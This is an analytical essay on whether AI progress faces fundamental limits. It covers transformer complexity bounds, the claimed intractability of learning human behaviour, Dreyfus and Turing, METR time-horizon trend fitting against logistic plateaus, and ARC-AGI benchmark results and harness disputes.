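Computer scientists write TC⁰ for the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve in a fixed number of steps with a reasonable number of gates. A transformer can't solve anything outside TC⁰ in one pass. (The proof assumes that the model stores numbers with limited precision, as real models do.)

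Tracking shuffled cups is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out where each one ends up after a list of shuffles, such as "swap the first and third". David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which allows the number of steps to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most experts believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow five cups through arbitrarily long lists in one pass, whatever its training data and however wide its layers. A fixed number of layers would be enough for four cups.

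Extra layers raise the limit, though, because a model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. It needs about 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million, so doubling the number of layers can square the length of the list it can handle. A larger model would still have a limit, but it could handle lists far longer than any a person would write.

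The model can also write down the position of the cups after each shuffle. Each pass then needs only the latest position and the next shuffle, so the model can follow a list of any length that fits in its context. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved more generally that if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. In outline, their proof has the model imitate a simple computer by writing one token for each step the computer takes. To read a memory cell, the model looks back to the last token that changed that cell.

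So even a proof that one method cannot do something may leave an easy way around the limit. The network stayed the same, and developers only had to let it write out its steps. The later proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The limit on a single pass is also poor evidence that AI lacks a human ability, because people can't work out the result of 1,000 shuffles at a glance either, and they also write down their steps.

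Some results of this kind lost a premise they relied on in October 2026, when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple either-or conditions can all be true at once, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published another refutation, based on an algorithm that Claude had found, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A stronger version of the hypothesis, which implied the original, is therefore also false. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song had used the stronger version to argue that, in general, nobody could compute a transformer's attention step in much less time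 than the square of the text's length. The main premise of their argument is now known to be false, but this does not by itself provide a faster method. The result about cups depends on neither hypothesis, only on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is still an open question.

### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a more ambitious argument, which would rule out reaching human-level AI through learning. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, so whatever companies build in the near future will be at best "decoys".

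They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. From these she must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be suitably human in that situation. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are suitably human, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the engineer's program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε can be very small, as long as it does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Beating chance by this margin seems far easier than building a machine that behaves like a person.

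The proof shows that if she had a fast method for this, she could also solve a problem known to be hard. She would be given examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and guaranteed that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. To find out which, the engineer could run her method on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat a coin toss, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, so a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems that seem to have none. If those problems have no fast solution, even one that uses random choices, the engineer's method cannot exist.

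This assumption could still be true after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because P versus NP is still open. But the refutation weakens what "intractable" can mean. One can now safely conclude only that the time needed grows faster than any polynomial, which may be much slower than the exponential growth one could previously hope to show.

The serious problem, which Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that an engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, whereas the proof requires one that works on any data a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is a very special case. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and people rarely produce strings of random symbols. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail completely on the artificial data in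 the hard problem, and so be no use for solving it.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things computers can already do. Every step of the proof still works if you replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The conclusion would then be that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done well since 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

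One way to repair the proof would be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones designed to be impossible to learn from examples, such as encryption. Guerzhoy replies that people do this with pen and paper, and that the task may become easy to learn if the data include what they write down. A defender of van Rooij could also reasonably ask anyone who thinks human data are special enough to be learnable to say what makes them so. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human behaviour to be learnable, but that leaves the question open, whereas *Reclaiming AI* claims to have settled it. The Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, described the theorem as holding without additional assumptions about the class of models, which is more accurate than the description in the paper's abstract.

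This argument applies equally to language models and to any other system that has to learn human behaviour from examples. If it were sound, more scaling would fail, and so would most of what critics such as LeCun and Sutton want to build instead.

### Turing and Dreyfus

Claims of this sort are as old as the field. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing discussed the objection that no machine will ever do certain things, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, or do something really new. He remarked that people seldom gave reasons for this objection, and suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose. In terms of the four claims, they went straight from "current systems lack A" to "no system could have it".

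Kurt Gödel's work and Turing's own had shown that for any machine of a certain kind, there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Turing accepted this, but replied that nobody had proved the human mind to be free of such formal limits, and the same reply works for the five cups.

However, Turing accepted that more of the existing method would not be enough in practice, so he was not predicting that scaling would suffice. He estimated that about 60 programmers might write a machine that could hold a convincing conversation if they worked for 50 years and never threw anything away. He said a faster method seemed desirable, and suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it.

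The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had much better reasons than Turing's imaginary opponents. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people can sense what matters in a situation without working through rules. AI researchers at the time were writing rules, and Dreyfus thought that more rules would not help, because a machine would need further rules to decide which ones applied, and then others to apply those. This argument is about the method itself and doesn't rely on a list of failures.

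Dreyfus had emphasised that good chess players see at once which part of the board deserves attention, while programs search through the possibilities. He was right about that difference, but playing chess well turned out not to require this human ability. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching some 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus did better on language and common sense. Hand-written rules never got very far, and progress came when researchers turned to a different method, as he had said they would have to, and built networks that learn from examples. However, Dreyfus also thought that human understanding depends on having a body and human needs, and he doubted that neural networks could generalise as people do without them. Language models have neither, yet they write better than most people. So Dreyfus was largely right that the old method would fail, but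 much less accurate about what would have to replace it. His record should worry anyone who is confident today about what must replace current methods.

### Making the claim testable

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus on this, but criticizes him for then arguing from ten requirements in one of his bets when he had already helped write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. It adds that several of the ten sound more like superintelligence. The criticism is partly fair, but Marcus can lose a bet with named requirements, and most claims about fundamental abilities can't be tested that way.

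Sutton complains that models stop learning when developers release them. The claim that "language models can't really learn" is too vague to test. A better version would be that, by the end of 2028, no system whose parameters stay fixed after release will do an unfamiliar office job after a month as well as the median of 50 adults who started on the same day with the same tools. This would apply to systems of any size, including those that keep notes.

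Under this wording, keeping a file of notes counts as the present method and changing the parameters counts as the new one, whether or not anyone calls that a paradigm shift. To make sure that a system failed because it couldn't learn, the organisers would need several quite different jobs, kept secret until the start, including some that involve no pictures or video. They would also need to measure how well each system did on its first day, since a system that started badly but improved as fast as the people would lack knowledge more than the ability to learn.

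The organisers should also run models of several sizes. If the gap to the human median shrinks steadily as the models grow, Sutton's side has lost the argument about scaling, even if no model passes by 2028. They should also include a system that updates its parameters and a fixed system matched to it as closely as possible. If the updating system learns the jobs and the fixed ones stay far behind at every size, Sutton would have good evidence for all four claims. If both fail, he may be right about what is missing, but there would be no evidence yet that his remedy supplies it.

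## Whether a trend line can distinguish lasting growth from a coming plateau

Most people who argue about a plateau extend the line on a chart of past progress, usually METR's chart of time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time). But growth that is about to level off can look much like growth that will continue, and the difference becomes obvious only after growth has begun to level off.

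### Two curves that start out the same

An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every period. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It begins like an exponential, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Its midpoint, or inflection point, comes halfway to the ceiling, where it gains the most per month. If the early doubling time is four months, the ceiling is K and the midpoint comes in month m, then in month t the curves are

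exponential = K · 2^((t − m)/4)

logistic = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/4))

Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives 1/(1 + 2^((t − m)/4)). A year before the midpoint, the ratio is 1/(1 + 1/8), or 8/9, so the logistic is only 11% below the exponential.

| Time | Logistic below exponential by | Doubling time at that moment's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the midpoint | 11% | 4.5 months |
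| 6 months before | 26% | 5.4 months |
| At the midpoint | 50% | 8 months |
| 6 months after | 74% | 15 months |
| 12 months after | 89% | 36 months |

METR's measurements of a single model are far too imprecise to show the early differences. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is 56% below the estimate, so even the 50% gap at the midpoint would fit inside the interval. The full interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

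A trend based on many models is more precise than any one of them. The models also take the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together. But even a precise trend gives little evidence about a distant ceiling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by a fraction h/K of its original value, where h is the current horizon and K is the ceiling. With a horizon of 27 hours, a ceiling of 40 hours would already have tripled the doubling time, an obvious change. A ceiling of 300 hours would have lengthened it by about 10%, which is roughly the largest change ErnestScribbler found when varying the treatment of the human timings.

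A steady trend is good evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but almost no evidence against one ten times higher. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR found in November, the trend would reach that higher level in a year.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that growth was already slowing. They used METR's results for the 15 models it classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons. The line accounted for 98% of the variation, and METR reported that a logistic curve would have its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own logistic curve and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

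They also proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the horizon and d is the model's release date. The function b is the base model's ability, and r is the ability added by training it to reason, which is zero for models without that training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Because the parts multiply, doubling b doubles the horizon whatever the value of r.

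When base ability (b) and reasoning (r) are both logistic curves, the best fit puts the midpoint of b at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the midpoint of r at 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from larger models and more data had begun to fade, and reasoning kept the total rising steeply for a while. Ge and colleagues expected a plateau once the gains from reasoning faded too, unless somebody found another breakthrough of similar size.

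They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured horizons. Its square root is the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
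| Two-part model, exponential parts | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic has by far the smallest error, but it was the only curve fitted to minimize that error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to task success rates. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

Measuring the error in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. If a curve is 10% off for a model with a horizon of 170 minutes, the error is 17 minutes, or 289 when squared. If the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes when the true figure is four, the squared error is only 16, so the 10% miss counts about 18 times as much as the twofold one. If the error were measured in logarithms, the twofold miss would count about 50 times as much as the 10% one. A fit in minutes is therefore mostly a fit to a year or so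 of recent releases, and a short stretch of almost any smooth curve looks fairly straight.

### The ceiling and what happened next

The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the midpoint, so the midpoint gives an estimate of where the single curve levels off. The midpoint fell between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, and *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists the two models' horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. That suggests about 1 hour 43 minutes at the midpoint and a ceiling of just under three and a half hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the published version of METR's original paper, puts o3 at around 110 minutes, which would raise the ceiling only to about 3 hours 40 minutes.

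A logistic curve with this midpoint and the lower ceiling, drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, would put GPT-4's horizon at about eight seconds. The measured horizon was about four minutes, 30 times as long. The error is small in minutes, which is why the fit could look so good.

Later models soon passed the ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. *AI Doubling Rate*, which tabulates METR's results, puts the model's time horizon at 4.8 hours. METR (2026) gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the ceiling, so this result was not decisive. But on 20 February, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, and even the lower end of that model's interval was well above three and a half hours.

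The two-part model lasted longer. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, METR's old rate, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.9 hours, they would have reached about 6 hours in July. A curve near 6 hours around its last midpoint should level off somewhere around 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached that level in February, and the best public models reached 27 hours in November, though on a different set of tasks. The seven-month exponential was also too low, at only about 9.5 hours by November.

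### A product of S-curves

One failed forecast doesn't refute the more general idea that exponential growth may consist of several S-curves, each of which eventually flattens. Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simple version of this idea, in which k equally steep logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together.

Before the first midpoint, every curve grows exponentially, so their product does too, at k times the rate of a single curve. Each time a curve passes its midpoint, it stops contributing much to growth, and the product grows more slowly. After the last midpoint, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. With three curves that each double in 12 months, the product at first doubles every 4 months, then roughly every 6, then every 12, and then levels off.

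The theorem shows that a long run of exponential growth is compatible with an eventual plateau. But it also implies that the doubling time should lengthen, whereas METR's measured doubling time has shortened since 2024. The theorem assumes that all the curves are growing from the start, while the fitted two-part model can allow for a speed-up because reasoning adds nothing until developers introduce it. Explaining the record of 2026 with S-curves therefore requires something new to have begun contributing, and AI's help with AI research is an obvious candidate. A forecast of a plateau then depends on how many more such contributions there will be, which can't be inferred from past horizons.

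Ge and colleagues agree on this last point, and leave the question of further breakthroughs to experts in the field. They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they do show this. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and note that nobody has validated their assumption that abilities multiply. In their abstract, however, they make a stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. That claim relied on a curve fitted to values in minutes for a handful of recent models, and the curve did badly almost at once.

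METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to doubt any particular estimate, but not a reason to think there is no ceiling.

### Does "slowing" depend on the scale?

Lewis raises a deeper objection to both sides. Saying that capability is growing exponentially, or slowing down, requires a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but an exam does not. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who scores 4, but not "50% better" in any useful sense.

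Suppose four successive models have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating. Measured in doublings, each gain is 1, so progress is steady. Measured by the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of doublings since the first model, the gains are 1, 0.58 and 0.42, so progress is slowing. All three scales put the models in the same order, and the data don't show which scale is right.

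Lewis thinks hours are a poor unit for measuring capability. METR's time horizon estimate rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same absurd result follows whenever the horizon more than doubles.

Lewis suggests that the trend is exponential because the time people need multiplies as problems get harder for them. A pupil may take minutes over a problem that a mathematician solves at a glance, and months over one that takes the mathematician a day. In METR's data, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the tasks it completes, so steady gains in the share of tasks completed appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

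The capability index has the same problem. Its units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as models improve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at the top and bottom. Both shapes explained about 86 or 87% of the variation in scores, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either, but the choice of shape changes the distances between models.

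Lewis is right about general capability, but the objection is weaker against forecasts about task length. Hours are equal units of time, so forecasting whether models will complete 100-hour software tasks by the end of 2027 does not require a theory of capability. A complete stop also looks the same on every scale that keeps the models in order, since three successive models at 8 hours give a flat line in both hours and doublings. But the date when growth begins to slow does depend on the scale. The fitted curve's midpoint, in June 2025, is where it stops accelerating in hours. On a logarithmic scale, the same curve slows from the beginning and has no inflection point.

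Lewis also suspects that the tests produced some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's collection combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and success on a long task depends on getting many steps right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like acceleration when models move on to the longer tasks. The capability index may have a similar problem, since benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. If so, the index and the time horizon share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

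Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another irregularity. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed most of this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was at 40.

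These two effects could explain much of the speed-up in 2024, but they are a less convincing explanation for what came later. If the easy stretch had been the main cause, growth should have slowed again once models passed 30 minutes. Instead, the doubling time kept falling.

### Errors at the end of the line

Many of the uncertainties in METR's method affect the newest models most, and that is where a bend would first appear.

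In March 2026, METR examined how its estimate for Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, would change under other reasonable choices:

- Other curves relating success to task length lowered it by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered it by 40%, from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks.
- Correcting for errors in the human timings might lower it by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

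METR had also just fixed a mistake in its calculations, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. But ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better. This happened because METR fits one smooth curve to all the tasks, and the horizon is the task length at which that curve drops to 50%. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the estimated horizon.

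These changes are as large as the difference between the two hypotheses. A logistic curve with an early doubling time of four months is 26% below the exponential six months before its midpoint, and 33% below four months before. Most of the alternative curves changed the estimates for older models less than the estimate for Opus 4.6, so a reasonable change of method could create or remove a bend at the end of the line. But it could not make a ceiling of 3.5 hours fit the data, since even 7 hours is twice that.

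The trend also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic's public models fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that this pattern no longer fits when the company's internal models are added. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) Outsiders usually have data only on the public models.

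*WeirdML Time Horizons* measures time horizons on a separate set of tasks, the WeirdML problems, using a language model's estimates of how long people would need to complete them. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but finds a similar growth rate, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). This suggests that the choice of tasks affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

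### The shortage of long tasks

Better statistics can't make up for missing tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks its largest source of uncertainty. In March, none of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further upward than downward, and why Lee wrote in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

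Adding harder tasks solves that problem but makes old and new results hard to compare. The estimated horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November, a doubling time of 7.7 months. Those two figures alone can't establish a severe slowdown, because the February estimate is so uncertain. If the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, the doubling time was 3.8 months, close to METR's own figure. If it was 66 hours, the horizon has fallen by more than half.

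Cotra's forecasts show how easy it is to read too much into one data point. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40 hours. In March, after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra, who had since joined METR, called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. The November estimate of 27 hours is only slightly above the original prediction. Because METR had changed its tasks, this doesn't prove that the January forecast was right, but the March correction now looks less necessary.

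Long tasks also take a lot of work to prepare. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts or designing the tasks. Such a project might take six months, and at the current doubling time, the best models' horizons would more than triple in that period.

### Which observations would favour either curve

The most useful sign of a plateau would be a doubling time that lengthens across several releases from different companies, all tested on the same tasks. On a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 3.6 months, the doubling time would reach about 4.7 months half a year before the midpoint and 7.2 months at the midpoint. If METR added new tasks, it would have to run older models on them too, to distinguish a change in the test from a change in the models.

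Success rates on tasks of similar length would help distinguish lasting growth from a coming plateau because they don't depend on a fitted curve. If models kept improving on 20-hour tasks while their success on 60-hour tasks stayed near zero for a year, that would be strong evidence of a ceiling between the two lengths. Steady gains at both lengths would suggest continued growth. Either result would be more convincing if another group also found it using different tasks and human timings.

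Forecasts made in advance would be a fairer test of exponential against logistic growth than fits to old data. If the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. If November 2026 was the midpoint of a logistic curve, the horizon will never exceed 54 hours. The two forecasts differ fivefold after a year, so good enough tests could decide between them.

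To confirm the exponential, evaluators would need many tasks that take people several weeks, but tasks of up to 100 hours could be enough to reveal the early plateau. A later plateau would be much harder to detect. If the midpoint is in November 2027, the horizon that month will be about 180 hours, compared with 270 under the exponential, and that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. Measurements in 2027 could therefore rule out a plateau that has already begun, but not one that begins in 2028.

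## Two supposed limits that were passed: unfamiliar games and original mathematics

Besides trend lines, people who expect progress to continue point to things AI has done that researchers said it could not do. Until 2026, many researchers doubted that a language model could learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, or do original mathematics.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 around his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles need only core knowledge that children typically have before the age of four, without language or facts.

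For years language models barely improved on these puzzles, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet responded that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid puzzles but required solvers to combine several rules. A person takes about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original. Language models without reasoning scored 0%, and ARC Prize (2025) presented the test as exposing gaps that scaling up does not close. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's model had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that four teams in its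 2026 competition had passed 85%, with a best score of 91.25%. The winner's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

A system can do well on the original puzzles without being general, though. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC data and can't do anything else. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles, and training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one chip.

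### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with guards, some of whom patrol. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

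ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games. About ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and the designers kept only games that at least two people completed. This is why ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, although a typical person can't solve them all. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder.

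The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needs:

level score = (h/a)²

Here h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and a is the number the AI used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it took 100, it would score (10/100)², or 1%. But to save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so any level a model finishes within this limit earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last one provides a third of the score. A model with a total below 1% must therefore have finished hardly any levels.

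The best models scored below 1% in March, and in May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still put both models below 0.5%. Scores then rose very fast. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models, whereas a provider's harness uses the memory features the developer built for its own model.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
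| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Chollet said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. He had expected saturation to take about a year, but it took about six months.

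ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark's makers had also wrongly expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it could solve. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI welcomed the public to the "AGI era" at the launch. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

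The comparison with people counts only actions. A model has no limit on how long it can think between moves, whereas the human testers had about 20 minutes per game and received a bonus for finishing, regardless of how many moves they took. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but its best run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each human attempt.

### Whether memory in the harness counts

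Most of the dispute over these scores concerns memory. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the score both scandalously bad and scandalously good.

OpenAI found two causes. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its moves and any brief notes in its replies. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 at a time, although some games run to hundreds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised Sol's score on the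 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off, but 62.7% in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. She is right that people should not compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two models used different harnesses. But her headline goes too far, because most of the gain came from the new model whichever harness is used to compare them. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. In OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 99.9%, while the company's estimate for Sol was around 30%, according to a comment on kibae's forum post *GPT-6 Astra*.

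In response to the dispute, Chollet said that a harness is unfair if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided testers state them and their cost. This seems right. The human testers remembered their reasoning from the previous move, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning. The standard harness still measures how well a model can recognize what will matter later and write it down, which is a useful skill. Models are improving at that too, but in either harness they lose what they learned when the game ends.

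ARC Prize also changed the scoring in April. It replaced the original baseline, the second-best human on each level, with the median human because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It also let a model earn slightly more than full marks on one level to make up for a poor score on another. ARC Prize estimates that the changes added half a percentage point to both human and AI scores, far too little to explain the rise.

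A more serious doubt is whether the games were really unfamiliar to Astra, since a developer can train a model on similar games just as it can on similar puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games use many mechanics missing from the public ones, so such training helps less, though it can still help. Outsiders don't know how much of this training OpenAI's model had.

### Marcus and the symbolic world models

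Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (December 2025) reported Marcus's view that language models lack world models. Nine months later, Astra was recording the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player was facing in notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote a small library of programs for the maze game. It began with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

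Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He has a good case that such models help. By July, the top harnesses on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had reached 99% to 100% on the public games, several of them by having a language model write a program that simulates the game. One of them, Retrodict, makes the language model check each proposed rule against all the moves so far before it makes another move.

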